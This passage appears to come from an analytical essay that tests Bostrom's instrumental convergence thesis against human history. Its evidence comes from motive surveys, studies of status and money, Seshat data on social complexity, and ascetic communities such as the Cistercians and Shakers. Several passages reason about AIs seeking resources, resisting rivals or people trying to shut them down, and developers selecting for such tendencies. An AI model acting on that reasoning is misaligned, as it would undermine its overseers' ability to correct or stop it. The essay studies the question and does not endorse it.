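This weakens the first step of the historical argument, that human societies have held very different values. If people under rival creeds had nearly the same priorities, their agreement about technology is not very surprising, and it would be closer to one case of convergence than to many.

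But the surveys may overstate the agreement, because their categories are so broad. A Confucian official and a Soviet factory manager could both rate security highly while one was thinking of the dynasty and the other of the revolution. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2014), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "Survey of World Views"*, deliberately covered a wider range of content. They found the largest differences in religion, everyday norms, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism, rather than in the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study. Materialism and Machiavellianism differed moderately. If serving a particular god or nation can be a final goal, as it clearly has been for many people, then societies did differ in some of their final goals. Saucier and colleagues' results suggest that step one is wrong about what people want in general but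 right about whom or what they want it for.

### What individual differences restore

If language group explains 7% to 17% of the variance in values, the other 83% to 93% is between people who speak the same language. Li and Zettler, in a review of research on personality and culture, warn that group averages often obscure this variety. Counting it recovers some of the diversity that is lost when only societies are compared.

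The status scores have an average of 4.60 and a standard deviation of 1.16, so about one person in twelve would score below 3, which means disagreeing on balance that they care about status. That is hundreds of millions of people in whom one of the supposedly decisive drives is weak. If they pursue money, tools and security as keenly as everyone else, the desire for status is probably not what makes those things attractive. Comparing them with everyone else would be a better test than another comparison of two governments, because the strength of the drive itself differs between the groups.

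Even though individuals vary in their motives, history would still be a limited test of convergence for arbitrary goals. Someone with little interest in status may have an ordinary fear of injury and love of family. People mostly differ in how they weigh the same motives, whereas an agent with arbitrary goals might have none of them. The people who decide whether a country builds railways may also vary less than the general population. Politics probably favours the ambitious, so a cabinet in Tokyo and a politburo in Moscow could resemble each other more than two random citizens would.

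### Is status an end in itself?

Bostrom's remark that people accumulate wealth largely for the sake of status and its rewards assumes that they want status for some deeper reason than habit. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, reviewed the research on this. They define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give someone who seems able to help them. They then set four requirements for calling a motive fundamental:

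1. Satisfying it affects long-term well-being and health.
2. It produces a wide range of goal-directed behaviour.
3. It does not derive from some other motive.
4. It operates across cultures, ages, sexes and personalities.

They conclude that the desire for status meets all four. In studies of friendship groups, workplaces and neighbourhoods, people with higher status were happier. When business students left their classmates for new colleagues, their happiness rose or fell with their standing. In a survey of 1,500 office workers, seven in ten said they would give up a pay rise for a better job title, and some file clerks preferred to become "data storage specialists". An analysis of 208 stress experiments also found that tasks on which others might judge the participants badly raised the stress hormone cortisol more than three times as much as tasks without an audience.

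The evidence that people want status as an end in itself is limited. The main rival theory is that people want respect because they want to belong, and several well-known lists of basic human motives leave status out. Anderson and colleagues answer that theory fairly well. Status still predicted well-being after researchers allowed for how accepted people felt, and people refuse to ask for help because they want to look competent, even though asking can make others like them. But status also brings influence and access to scarce resources, and Anderson and colleagues test less thoroughly whether people want it for those benefits. The clerks who gave up a raise for a title, for example, may have been hoping for a better job later.

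The review's best evidence that the desire for status is universal is a study of more than 60,000 people in 123 countries, in which feeling respected went with greater well-being in every region. That study measured well-being, not how hard people pursue respect, and Anderson and colleagues admit that there is little cross-cultural research on status. They also suggest that the desire could be universal without having evolved. Every human group has differences of status, and high status brings benefits in all of them, so people anywhere would have reason to learn to want it. That is a small example of instrumental convergence, although only among humans living with other humans.

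The desire for status has no fixed direction, which is a greater difficulty for the shared-drives objection. People seek status by doing whatever their neighbours admire. In many small traditional societies this means becoming a better hunter, and in a design firm it means having better ideas. People in the United States try to impress a supervisor with their competence, while people in Latin America put more effort into showing warmth. We can therefore expect a universal desire for status to produce competition for standing in every society, but not necessarily competition over steel production.

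Fear of attack and love of comfort may lead societies to pursue technology more reliably than the desire for status does, but the worked example's 0.90 probability of convergence under shared drives now looks rather high. If that probability were 0.70, updating on the historical record would give general pursuit a probability of 54% and shared drives 40%.

### Money as tool and as drug

Money is a good case for asking whether people seek general-purpose means by reasoning or by drive, because it is useful for almost anything and too new for anyone to have evolved a dedicated desire for it. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) notes that money is only about 3,000 years old, which leaves little time for genetic adaptation, and that people from cultures without money quickly learn to use it. Steam engines and rifles are more recent still. People who pursue such things either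 have worked out what they are for or are drawn to them by some older motive.

Lea and Webley call these possibilities Tool Theory and Drug Theory. According to Tool Theory, people want money only because, and only as far as, they can exchange it for things they already want. According to Drug Theory, money also acts on the mind directly by triggering a motive that evolved for something else, much as saccharin tastes sweet without providing sugar. On this view, people go on wanting money even when it is of no use to them.

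A lot of behaviour fits Tool Theory. People quickly lose interest in a currency when they can no longer buy things with it. During decades of high inflation in Latin America and Africa, people gave up on their local money but still wanted dollars. Credit and debit cards also spread quickly, although they look nothing like coins.

Other findings fit less well with the idea that money is only a tool. Children overestimate the size of coins compared with similar objects. People respond to the number printed on their money as well as to what it will buy, a mistake economists call money illusion. Misers hoard money they will never spend. Young adults in Britain feel that money is not an appropriate present for their mothers, even though a mother could use it to buy exactly what she wants. Lea and Webley conclude that money is both a tool and a drug, and suggest that its appeal draws on two older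 human instincts, for trading and for playing with objects.

Some of this evidence for a drug-like effect is weaker than Lea and Webley suggest. Money illusion could just be bad arithmetic, and they report that researchers traced it to people's difficulty keeping both real and nominal values in mind. The taboo on cash presents may show only that people care about things besides usefulness, which is also why Thorstad would not rob a bank. *Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006), a published comment, objects that the distinction between tool and drug is too loose to reveal much about money. Lea and Webley concede that, with enough ingenuity, either metaphor could be stretched to cover everything. Their reply to critics, *Money: Motivation, metaphors, and mores* (2006), still holds that money is best seen as both a tool and a drug.

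The tool-like part matters most for the historical argument. People never evolved a desire for money, yet one culture after another has adopted it, and people switch between forms of it as their usefulness changes. This is about the best human evidence that usefulness alone can lead people to pursue something. The evidence is limited because people use money to get food, comfort, company and respect, which are all human ends. An agent with other ends might also reason its way to the same means, as Bostrom's thesis predicts, but the history of money includes no such agent.

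### How much ambition is learned

The psychologist Gordon Allport's idea of "functional autonomy", which Lea and Webley mention, further complicates the drug-like part. It describes a motive that began as a means to something else and came to be pursued for its own sake. The miser presumably first wanted money to buy things. If this is common, then some human final goals are old instrumental goals, and it may be impossible to say clearly whether a given adult pursues power by drive or by reasoning.

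Some people go further and argue that most human ambition is instrumental. A newborn has no concept of death, so it can't have an innate fear of death itself. It feels pain and hunger, and only later learns that dying would end everything it cares about. A company director may fight for a larger budget to keep a promise to shareholders, and take no pleasure in ordering people about. Even Anderson and colleagues, who think the desire for status is fundamental, say that few if any scholars believe in a fundamental human need to gain influence through fear and intimidation. If this is right, the shared-drives objection exaggerates how much of the human pursuit of power comes directly from evolution, and an agent's lack of a drive to dominate would be a weaker reason to expect it not to seek power.

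I think this view is partly right, but it helps the historical argument less than it appears to. When people explain why they want power or money, they usually end up saying that they want to be admired, live comfortably or look after a family. People share those goals too, so the objection keeps most of its force if it is restated to be about the drives that power serves instead of drives for power.

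A more radical version holds that people begin life with very few innate motives, chiefly curiosity and a general urge to control their surroundings, and that they learn to want status because it gives them control. This would seriously undermine the argument that human history is a weak test of convergence. Perhaps any agent that has to learn about a complicated world needs something like curiosity and an urge for control. The shared human drive would then be an example of convergence instead of a rival explanation for what looks like convergence in human history.

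Many human motives look too peculiar to be by-products of a general wish for control. People seek revenge even when it ruins everything else they want, and nobody needs to work out that revenge would be useful before desiring it. Revenge, pride and a sense of fairness make much more sense as adaptations to life in small groups of hunter-gatherers. Other social animals also have status hierarchies. People differ enormously in the strength of their social emotions but not much in their ability to carry out difficult plans, which suggests that competence doesn't depend on having the full set. How many motives are innate is still an open question, and questionnaires are poorly suited to settling it, because someone born wanting respect and someone who learned that respect is useful would give the same answer.

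### From shared drives to shared technology

Even a perfect survey of motives would not be enough to establish the shared-drives objection. Finding that a drive is universal would make it a possible cause of convergence, but would not show that it was the cause, or that societies without it would have acted differently. Similarly, people in all industrial societies breathe oxygen, and there would be no factories without it, but oxygen does not explain why Japan and the Soviet Union built them.

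A factor that is the same everywhere can't explain differences by itself. People had roughly the same drives for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine. Fear of foreign guns was presumably about as common in nineteenth-century China as in Japan, so it can't explain why Japan's reforms went so much further. The usefulness of technology can't explain this either, since foreign rifles were equally useful to both countries.

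Progress would require evidence linking differences in motives to differences in what people or societies later do. Pick and colleagues suggest that later research could use their data to test whether a country's motives predict its level of innovation. A correlation would be hard to interpret, because technology can also change motives. Germany and Austria had the two lowest scores for self-protection in the first wave, plausibly because people in safe, rich countries have less reason to worry about dangerous strangers.

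## Statistical comparisons of past societies

To find out why societies converged, researchers need to compare societies that differ in the suspected cause. They can do this with Seshat, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence on farming, weapons, government and religion over about 10,000 years. Peter Turchin and a large group of scientists, historians and archaeologists have used it to study how alike complex societies are and what made them grow.

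### How alike complex societies are

Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*, chose 30 regions, three in each of ten parts of the world. Within each part, centralised societies had appeared early in one region, late in another and at a date in between in the third. The researchers listed the societies that occupied each region at every century mark, from as early as 9600 BCE to as late as 1900 CE. The resulting 414 societies ranged from independent villages to empires. The researchers recorded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics: population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money.

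Every pair of characteristics was correlated, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.88. A single scale captured 77.2% of the variation between societies, although the researchers had expected to need two, one for size and hierarchy and one for everything else. They also fitted the relationships on nine parts of the world and used them to predict the tenth. On a measure where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.91 for North America but 0.08 for Southeast Asia, where there were eight societies to predict.

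Large societies therefore developed similar institutions even on continents that had no contact with each other. The likely reason is that an empire is hard to hold together without records or a chain of command. That supports the usefulness claim, at least for people who want to run an empire. It is much weaker support for the pursuit claim, because the scale shows only which features occur together, and a village with no writing, money or officials fits that pattern as well as Rome does.

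Societies tended to move up the scale over time, but they also moved down it. According to *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, many societies shrank because they did not develop the institutions needed to control a larger area. The upward trend could arise even if most societies did not seek to grow, since large states absorb small ones. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that some collapses do not appear in the data because another large state immediately took over the region.

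### What predicted growth and better weapons

*Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) tested 17 possible causes of growth in social complexity, in more than 100,000 combinations, using data on 373 societies from 35 regions. It checked whether a factor in one century predicted a society's size, hierarchy or specialised government in the next, after accounting for their earlier levels.

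Farming and warfare were much better predictors than the other factors tested. Societies became larger and more complex where farming was older and more productive, and where military technology was more advanced. The strongest predictor was the spread of iron and cavalry. In the fitted equation for size, a society with both is about twice as large a century later as it would be without them. (The equation adds 0.16 for each on a scale where one unit is a tenfold increase, and 10^0.32 is about 2.1.) Farming alone did not always produce large states. Of 88 regions where it was common by 500 BCE, 23% had produced no state larger than 100,000 square kilometres by 1500 CE.

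Two religious explanations, belief in supernatural punishment for wrongdoing and human sacrifice, had no statistically significant effect on any of the three outcomes. This gives the historical argument some support, because we would expect it if a society's creed had little influence on whether it grew. But both variables are crude measures of what a society ultimately values, and the outcomes were size and organisation, not the pursuit of technology.

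An earlier study, *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), recorded whether each of 373 societies in 35 regions used each of 46 military technologies. Military technology advanced faster when world population was larger, in regions close to the Silk Routes across Eurasia, and after iron and cavalry had arrived. It was also more advanced in societies whose languages were related to those of other well-armed societies. Productive farming had a weaker effect. The size of a state and the sophistication of its government had no detectable effect. Societies in the Arabian Peninsula, for example, were fairly small in the early first millennium CE, but they adopted much of the Eurasian military package around 300 CE, as trade tied them more closely to the Roman and Persian empires.

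### Disputes about the data

*History by the numbers?* (Tosh, Ferguson and Seoighe, 2018) criticised the claim that complexity has a single dimension. According to *Reply to Tosh et al* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2018), the critics cited an earlier study that had found a second dimension. Currie and colleagues replied that the study's sample was weighted towards small societies and that its second dimension reflected the difference between farmers and foragers. The critics also proposed population density as a dimension. Currie and colleagues objected that a small, simple society can be very densely populated if it has rich resources.

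In *Historians Respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, a critique of another Seshat paper, on moralising gods, Slingerland objected that it was unclear how much expert historians had helped code the data. For the 2018 study, Turchin and colleagues report that research assistants collected the data under expert guidance and that experts checked all of it. About 3,700 of the 21,000 data points were missing, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. Excluding every society with missing data would have discarded nearly half the data and left a single observation for Australia and Oceania.

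The coding of weapons has a different weakness. A society scores 1 for a weapon if there is evidence that it used the weapon and 0 if there is none. A society that archaeologists have barely studied may therefore look less well armed than it was. If large states left more evidence, this rule would exaggerate the link between weapons and size.

In *The two types of society*, Miranda and Freeman (2020) reanalysed an improved version of Seshat and found that 271 societies fell into two broad types, with five smaller groups inside them. This differs somewhat from a smooth scale, but it comes from the same databank. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative research on history, found eight quantitative works on social complexity, six of which draw on Seshat. Any systematic error in Seshat's coding could affect all six, so their agreement is weaker evidence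 than agreement between six separate datasets.

### Galton's problem

Societies are not independent of each other either, since they copy customs from their neighbours and inherit them from common ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the scientist Francis Galton. In 1888 he heard the anthropologist Edward Tylor present a statistical comparison of customs in many societies, and asked how many of the cases were independent.

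For example, stateless people on the steppes north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, which then spread to every major region of the world. Turchin and colleagues count this as a single invention. The many later societies with cavalry therefore did not each work out independently that soldiers on horseback would be useful.

Copying still provides some evidence about pursuit, because a ruler who copies a neighbour's cavalry has to want it. Conquest provides less, because an invading army that brings its own horses changes the weapons in a region without the previous inhabitants choosing anything. In their study of military technology, Turchin and colleagues leave it to future work to separate regions that adopted foreign weapons from regions where conquerors imposed them.

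The number of independent cases depends on the technology. Farming villages arose separately in about a dozen regions, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. People also invented writing independently in western Eurasia, East Asia and Mesoamerica. Farming and writing are therefore better examples than cavalry for someone defending the historical argument.

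### Effective sample size

A standard formula shows how quickly dependence reduces the value of extra cases. Suppose there are *n* cases, all equally variable, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. Their average is then only as precise as the average of this many independent cases:

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 30 regions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 30 / 15.5, or about 1.9. Adding more regions barely helps, because this number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 2 here.

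| Assumed correlation *ρ* | 30 regions count as | 414 societies count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.3 | 80.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

We can model each outcome as the sum of a part shared by all the cases and a part specific to that case. The limit exists because averaging over more cases cancels out the specific parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. With a correlation of 0.5, the shared part accounts for half the variance, and adding more historical cases does not reduce it.

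These correlations are assumptions, and the main results of the Seshat studies do not provide estimates to replace them. The correlations of 0.49 to 0.88 in the 2018 study are between characteristics, such as population and writing, and do not measure how closely one society resembles another. The nearest published figure is the effect of linguistic relatedness on military technology. Turchin and colleagues find that when the measure of military technology among a region's linguistic relatives is one standard deviation higher, the region's own military technology is 0.037 standard deviations higher a century later. This is the additional effect over one century, after allowing for the weapons the region already had, and such small effects could add up to a strong resemblance over thousands of years.

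Assuming the same correlation for every pair is also unrealistic. Before 1492, Mexico had much less contact with Egypt than Syria did. If the 30 regions formed two blocks of 15, with a correlation of 0.5 within each block and none between them, they would count as 3.75 independent cases instead of 1.9. So contact between societies does not reduce history to one or two cases.

### A cause that never varies

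Isolation rules out copying and common ancestry as explanations for similarities between civilisations. But even a dozen perfectly isolated civilisations would all consist of humans, so they would still share the drives from the earlier Bayesian example.

Turchin and colleagues describe the general problem as an "uninformative dataset", in which a possible cause or the outcome hardly varies. If they had studied only Eurasian societies after horse riding had spread everywhere, they could not have detected the effect of cavalry. They needed earlier Eurasian societies and, above all, American ones, where cavalry arrived very late. Even then, they could not separate the effects of iron and cavalry, because the two usually appeared together.

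The same problem is much worse for human drives. A simplified version of the researchers' statistical model is:

later outcome = *a* + *g* × cause + other terms

Here *a* is a constant and *g* is the size of the cause's effect. If the cause is having human drives, its value is 1 for every society, and the equation contains only the sum *a* + *g*. A large effect of drives with a small constant fits the data exactly as well as no effect with a larger constant. More societies would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not help divide it between *a* and *g*. Data on differences in the strength of people's drives would help, but researchers cannot collect it from the subjects of the first Mesopotamian empires.

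This does not undermine the finding that warfare led to larger states, since warfare varied a great deal. But the estimated effect of iron and cavalry comes from societies of people, who mostly do not want to be killed or enslaved. The effect might be much smaller for beings that did not mind, and the data cannot show whether it would be.

The measure of warfare partly depends on human motives. Direct evidence about the severity of war is patchy, so Turchin and colleagues use military technology as a substitute, reasoning that people invest in expensive armour and defences when their neighbours threaten them. In human societies with good records, the correlation between military technology and the severity of war is above 0.9, but an agent indifferent to its own destruction might face an equally serious threat and buy no armour.

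### Rivals

A society can also acquire better weapons because of its situation, whatever its members want. Nearly all the societies in Seshat had rivals. Turchin and colleagues describe how a successful weapon put "existential pressure" on nearby societies to adopt it. In Hawaii, at least four chiefdoms shared the islands when James Cook's expedition arrived in 1778. Once Western arms became available, one of the rulers, Kamehameha I, used them to conquer the rest.

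Rivalry is easier to study than human drives because its intensity varies. The finding that states grew more where military technology was more advanced suggests that part of the convergence depended on competition. But closeness to the Silk Routes measures both how exposed a region was to powerful enemies and how soon its people heard about new inventions, so the two causes are hard to separate.

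These data include no example of Bostrom's singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. The closest historical equivalent is a dominant empire, but even that faces rebels, neighbours and ambitious generals. China's slow reforms after its long dominance in Asia suggest that weaker rivalry can mean less interest in new technology, but the officials responsible were human, so the case does not show how an agent with non-human goals would behave.

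One reply is that AIs may well have rivals. The companies and governments that build AIs compete, and an AI might have to contend with other AIs or with people trying to shut it down. In that case, human history would be more relevant.

The reply is partly right, but competition between developers works differently from competition between AIs. Developers are people, so their rivalry is another case of humans responding to a threat. It could still lead them to build AIs that seek resources or resist interference, if such systems won more contracts or battles. The AIs would then have those tendencies because developers selected for them, much as conquest removes badly defended states. This would not show that a wide range of goals leads to the same behaviour without such selection.

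When AIs compete directly, much depends on what each would lose if defeated. A conquered people usually loses land, freedom or lives, which hardly anyone is willing to give up. An AI that only wanted someone to develop a malaria vaccine would lose nothing it cared about if a rival developed one first, and might do best to hand its laboratory over to that rival. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have good reason to resist a rival that wanted the same steel for staples.

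## Creeds that renounce wealth, status or survival

People in every society have had human drives, but some have tried hard to overcome theirs. Monks, nuns and members of religious communes have given up property, rank, sex and occasionally their lives because they thought something else mattered more. If such people still gathered land and improved their tools, then even those who want neither comfort nor standing seem to be drawn to technology. This is the best version of the reply from ideological diversity, which is that human creeds have differed enough for their followers' agreement about means to be informative.

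### Ideologies as ends and as means

A creed adds to the variety of final goals only if its followers want something different for its own sake. The Cold War is a weaker example than it looks because both sides wanted material abundance. Marx expected full communism to arrive once wealth was abundant enough to supply everyone according to need. In 1961 the Soviet Communist Party adopted a programme that promised to overtake American production per person within the decade. Liberal governments also promised their voters rising living standards. Much of the quarrel was over whether planners or markets would supply the goods sooner and share them more fairly. Since the two sides' goals overlapped this much, it is no surprise that they sought similar means.

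When people drop a doctrine because it doesn't work, that suggests they held it as a means to something else. After 1978 China's leaders replaced much of their central planning with markets and kept seeking national wealth and strength, so planning seems to have been largely a means for them. Other communists valued equality or the end of exploitation for its own sake, and some died for it. But they and their opponents both wanted abundance, even though they disagreed about who should share in it.

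Religious renunciation is a better test, because the people who practised it denied that abundance was worth having. But a vow shows what someone wishes to want, which may not be what they do want. These cases are therefore useful only to the extent that people escaped the usual human drives.

### Cistercian monasteries

Reforming monks founded the Cistercian order in France in 1098 to live strictly by the sixth-century Rule of St Benedict. *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* (Andersen, Bentzen and colleagues, 2015) reports that statutes of 1134 required the monks to live by their own labour and forbade them to draw income from parish churches, other people's tithes, dependent peasants, mills or ovens. The monks also banned work they considered useless, such as painting pictures and decorating books.

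The order nevertheless became rich. Its monks gathered land into compact farms called granges, irrigated it, bred horses and cattle, and sold wool. According to one historian whom Andersen and colleagues cite, every monastery had a water-powered factory, often as large as its church. The monks used water power to crush wheat, sieve flour, full cloth and tan leather. The statutes banned mills as a source of income, so milling the monks' own grain need not have broken them. Some historians have suggested that the monks wanted to save labour so that they had more time for prayer. If so, a final goal with no material content led them to seek better machinery, much as Bostrom would predict.

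Scholars disagree about how inventive the Cistercians were. According to an account of monastic inventions from the University of Texas at Austin (2025), many elements of the heavy plough were already old, and the monks improved the design and spread it among their houses. *Cistercian Expansion and Industrial Water Mill Infrastructure in Twelfth-Century France* argues that the order's success depended on water mills that existed before 1098. Lucas (2006), in *The role of the monasteries in the development of medieval milling*, names two works from the 1930s, by Lewis Mumford and Marc Bloch, as especially influential in presenting monasteries as promoters of technology.

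*Ecclesiastical Lordship, Seigneurial Power and the Commercialization of Milling in Medieval England*, a later book on more than thirty English religious houses, disputes that picture. It finds that the acquisition of mills depended on such things as the size, wealth and location of a house's estates. A defender of the historical argument could welcome this finding, since it fits the idea that mills are useful whatever their owner believes. A sceptic could reply that the monks behaved like ordinary landlords because they were ordinary landlords in most respects.

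Andersen and colleagues also measured the order's effect on English growth. They compared the share of each county's religious houses that were Cistercian (about a tenth of 776 houses nationally) with the county's population growth between 1377 and 1801. They used population as a proxy for productivity because a more productive county could support more people in this period. They found that counties with a larger Cistercian share grew faster, even after allowing for soil, coal, Roman roads and several other factors. The other main orders, including the Benedictines, had no detectable effect.

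The Cistercians might have settled in counties that would have grown anyway. Andersen and colleagues therefore used royal forests to estimate the order's own effect. The order liked remote sites, and a third of its English houses first stood in or near royal forests, so a county with a royal forest was more likely to have a Cistercian house. The researchers argue that the forests did not otherwise affect later growth, once they had allowed for how much of the county they covered. On this estimate, a county with at least one Cistercian house was about 65% more densely populated by 1801 than it would have been without one (0.5 on a logarithmic scale). Only eight counties had no Cistercian house, so this figure depends on a small comparison group.

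The timing makes the result weak evidence about the monks themselves. Counties with a Cistercian house averaged 32 people per square kilometre in both 1377 and 1600, while the other counties rose from 29 to 31. By 1801 the figures were 64 and 53. The gap widened mostly after Henry VIII's government had closed the monasteries between 1536 and 1540. Andersen and colleagues think that any gains from the monks' better technology would have appeared while the monks were still there. They suggest instead that the monks spread a respect for hard work among their neighbours, who passed it on to their children. If they are right, the extra growth came from farmers and weavers who worked as hard as the monks but had not taken their vows.

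The monks also kept some ordinary drives. They needed food and shelter, and they cared enough about their order's reputation to exaggerate in their propaganda how smoothly good practice spread between houses. Above all, each monk hoped to go to heaven. Weber, whom Andersen and colleagues quote, wrote that ascetic discipline "assured the salvation of his soul". Someone who gives up comfort for eternal life still cares about his own survival and welfare. Lay brothers and hired labourers, who had renounced less, did much of the farm work. The lay brothers took vows of chastity and obedience but lived by easier rules than the monks.

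Landowners who wanted to save their souls gave the order land near royal forests, where forest law made it of little use to anyone else. The king could charge the monks for grazing, which they paid for by selling wool. Monks who had to live off poor land had good reason to farm it well, whatever they believed.

### Buddhist monasteries in China

A Buddhist monk's official aim was to end craving and, with it, the cycle of rebirth, so in theory he was not even seeking eternal life. According to Gernet's *Buddhism in Chinese Society* (1995), the monastic codes that came to China from India barred monks from handling gold or silver, dealing in precious metals, and buying and selling. One code required a monk who had to dig up buried money without a servant's help to wear a triple blindfold and wrap his hands in cloth.

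The codes also explain how lending became acceptable. In one story, lay donors give money for the upkeep of a monastery, and the monks lock it in their treasury. The donors later find that nobody has done the repairs and ask why the monks haven't lent the money at interest. The monks consult the Buddha, who allows it as long as the community benefits. When some borrowers can't repay, he tells the monks to demand written contracts and collateral worth twice the loan. According to an article in Education About Asia, the donors were impatient because a gift earned them religious merit only if the monks used it.

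Under the Tang dynasty (618–907), large monasteries owned shops, inns, mills and oil presses. They also ran pawnshops, a practice Gernet thinks may have come from India. The Ching-t'u monastery at Dunhuang, on the western frontier, had fifty to seventy residents and collected more than 60 shih (about 3,600 litres) of flour a year in rent from its mills. The An-kuo nunnery got 95% of the wheat, millet and hemp it received between 884 and 886 from mill rents.

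Gernet begins with the story of a sixth-century merchant on the Yangtze who heard a monk preach, decided that his treasure was a burden, and sank one of his two laden boats in the deepest part of the river. Before he could sink the other, some monks begged him to spend its cargo on pious works. The monks shared his creed, but unlike him they considered how the cargo could serve it.

Gernet's evidence needs some care. Silk (1999), in *Marginal Notes on a Study of Buddhism, Economy and Society in China*, finds several mistakes, including the merchant's nationality, and says that Gernet sometimes adopts the prejudices of his Chinese sources. Overmyer (1995), in a review of *Buddhism in Chinese Society*, points out that most of the passages Gernet translates come from scholars and officials outside Buddhism. These writers had reason to dwell on greedy monks. The figures for mill rents are more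 reliable because they come from the monasteries' own accounts.

Personal greed cannot be the whole explanation. The monk Shen-ts'ou (744–817) lived like an ascetic, and people were so impressed that they gave him large sums, all of which he paid into his monastery's loan fund. But the monks as a group still wanted security and goodwill. The Ching-t'u monastery gave banquets for officials and famous visitors, and Gernet suggests that monasteries were more willing to lend to officials whose influence might be useful. The Association for Asian Studies' *Entrepreneurship in Asia* adds that lending kept monasteries in contact with lay society and helped Buddhism to flourish.

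Monasteries also competed with others for water. Mills slowed the current in the irrigation canals, and in 764 officials asked the emperor to destroy more than seventy mills belonging to princes, princesses, and Buddhist and Taoist monasteries. Religious communities that had renounced the world had invested in the same machines, on the same canals, as royalty living in luxury. This is very strong evidence for the defender of convergence, although flour was valuable to anyone who had to feed people.

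### The Shakers

The Shakers were a Christian sect that began in England and settled in the United States in the late eighteenth century. They gave up private property, war and sex. Giving up sex meant giving up having children, which is about as complete a renunciation as possible in evolutionary terms. *Productivity of a Commune* (Coşgel and Murray, 1997) quotes an elder who told them in the winter of 1782–83 "to possess as though you possessed not". From 1795, members signed a covenant that gave their property to the church.

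The Shakers were also enthusiastic about machinery. A Shaker history, *Shakerism, Its Meaning and Message* (reproduced by Pass the WORD Services, 2013), lists dozens of inventions, including a revolving oven and a machine for filling seed bags. It says there is no virtue in hard labour "when a consecrated brain can work out an easier method".

Some claims about Shaker inventions are doubtful. The best known is that Tabitha Babbitt thought of the circular saw after noticing that men sawing wood wasted half of every stroke. But Mills Archive's *Tabitha Babbitt* (2020) says that a British patent of 1777 had already mentioned such a saw in passing, as if it were nothing new. Yuko (2025), in *How the Shakers Improved These 4 Everyday Objects*, credits the Shakers with improving flat brooms and washing machines, not inventing them. By 1800 a Shaker had made a vice for holding broom bristles flat.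 Members of a single village cut, printed and filled nearly a million seed packets between 1834 and 1840. Who first thought of the saw hardly matters for the question of convergence, because a community that works this hard to improve its tools is pursuing technology.

Coşgel and Murray compared Shaker farms and workshops with random samples of their neighbours in the censuses from 1850 to 1880. The Shakers were generally about as productive, even though nobody's share of the output depended on how hard they worked. So a farm could be efficient without the prospect of personal gain. Coşgel and Murray mention several possible replacements for it, including the belief that work was a form of worship, concern for other members, peer pressure and shame. An agent without human social emotions might have a substitute for the belief about work, but probably not for shame.

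People also joined to meet ordinary needs. Coşgel (2022), in *An Economic Approach to Religious Communes*, reports that one Shaker community grew when the American economy shrank, and that men who joined in bad times were less likely to stay. A young Shaker could expect to live at least ten years longer than other people of the same age at the time. Someone could want to join for the meals and company as well as the doctrine.

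Celibacy also gave the Shakers a practical reason to prosper. They could keep up their numbers only by attracting outsiders, and a hungry commune would presumably have attracted few. They bought land until neighbours and state legislators became alarmed. Membership peaked at 3,842 in 1850, and by the end of the century the remaining members owned thousands of acres that they had too few people to work. The elder Frederick Evans supported a national land reform partly because he hoped it would solve this problem. Instrumental reasoning explains why the Shakers bought farmland while they were growing, but it doesn't explain as well why they kept it as their numbers fell.

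### Riches as a by-product

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905), the sociologist Max Weber cites John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religion would always undermine itself because it made people hard-working and frugal, which made them rich, and riches made them proud and worldly. Weber thought this described how Protestant discipline had contributed to capitalism, because believers who worked hard and disapproved of luxury had little to do with their profits except invest them.

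A monastery can become the richest landowner in its valley even if none of its monks loves money. Suppose a monastery and a noble family have the same income and earn 5% a year on whatever they reinvest. If the monks reinvest 20% of their income and the family 5%, the monks' income grows by 1% a year and the family's by 0.25%. After two centuries, the monks' income is about 7.3 times what it was and the family's about 1.6 times. The monastery also has no heirs to divide the estate or gamble it away.

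Wealth gained this way is poor evidence for the pursuit claim, because the people who gained it weren't pursuing it. An agent with some other final goal would grow rich by the same route only if it also worked steadily and consumed little. Prosperity may also have been a by-product of schooling. The Economic History Society's *Pre-Reformation Roots of the Protestant Ethic* notes that the economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant parts of Prussia prospered because Luther's followers learned to read the Bible, and so were better schooled.

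Wesley's advice fits the convergence thesis better than his prediction does. He told Methodists to earn and save all they could in order to give all they could. For a Methodist who followed this advice, money was an instrumental goal that served the final goal of charity.

### People who refused

The Cistercians, the Chinese monks and the Shakers all prospered, which is one reason economic historians study them. A fair sample also has to include people who renounced wealth and stayed poor, or who turned down useful tools.

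Francis of Assisi, a cloth merchant's son, wanted his friars to own nothing, either individually or as a group. His Rule of 1223 forbade them to accept coins, even through an intermediary. The order soon had thousands of members, who needed houses, churches and books, and the popes got round this problem by owning these things on the friars' behalf. Strict friars, known as the Spirituals, objected that this was poverty in name only. Most friars thought they couldn't preach or study without the arrangement.

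The dispute turned violent. In 1318 the Inquisition had four Spirituals burned at Marseille. In 1322 Pope John XXII gave up the papacy's ownership of most of the friars' goods, and a year later he declared it heretical to say that Christ and the apostles had owned nothing. The quarrel over how to live in poverty continued, and in 1517 Pope Leo X formally divided the order.

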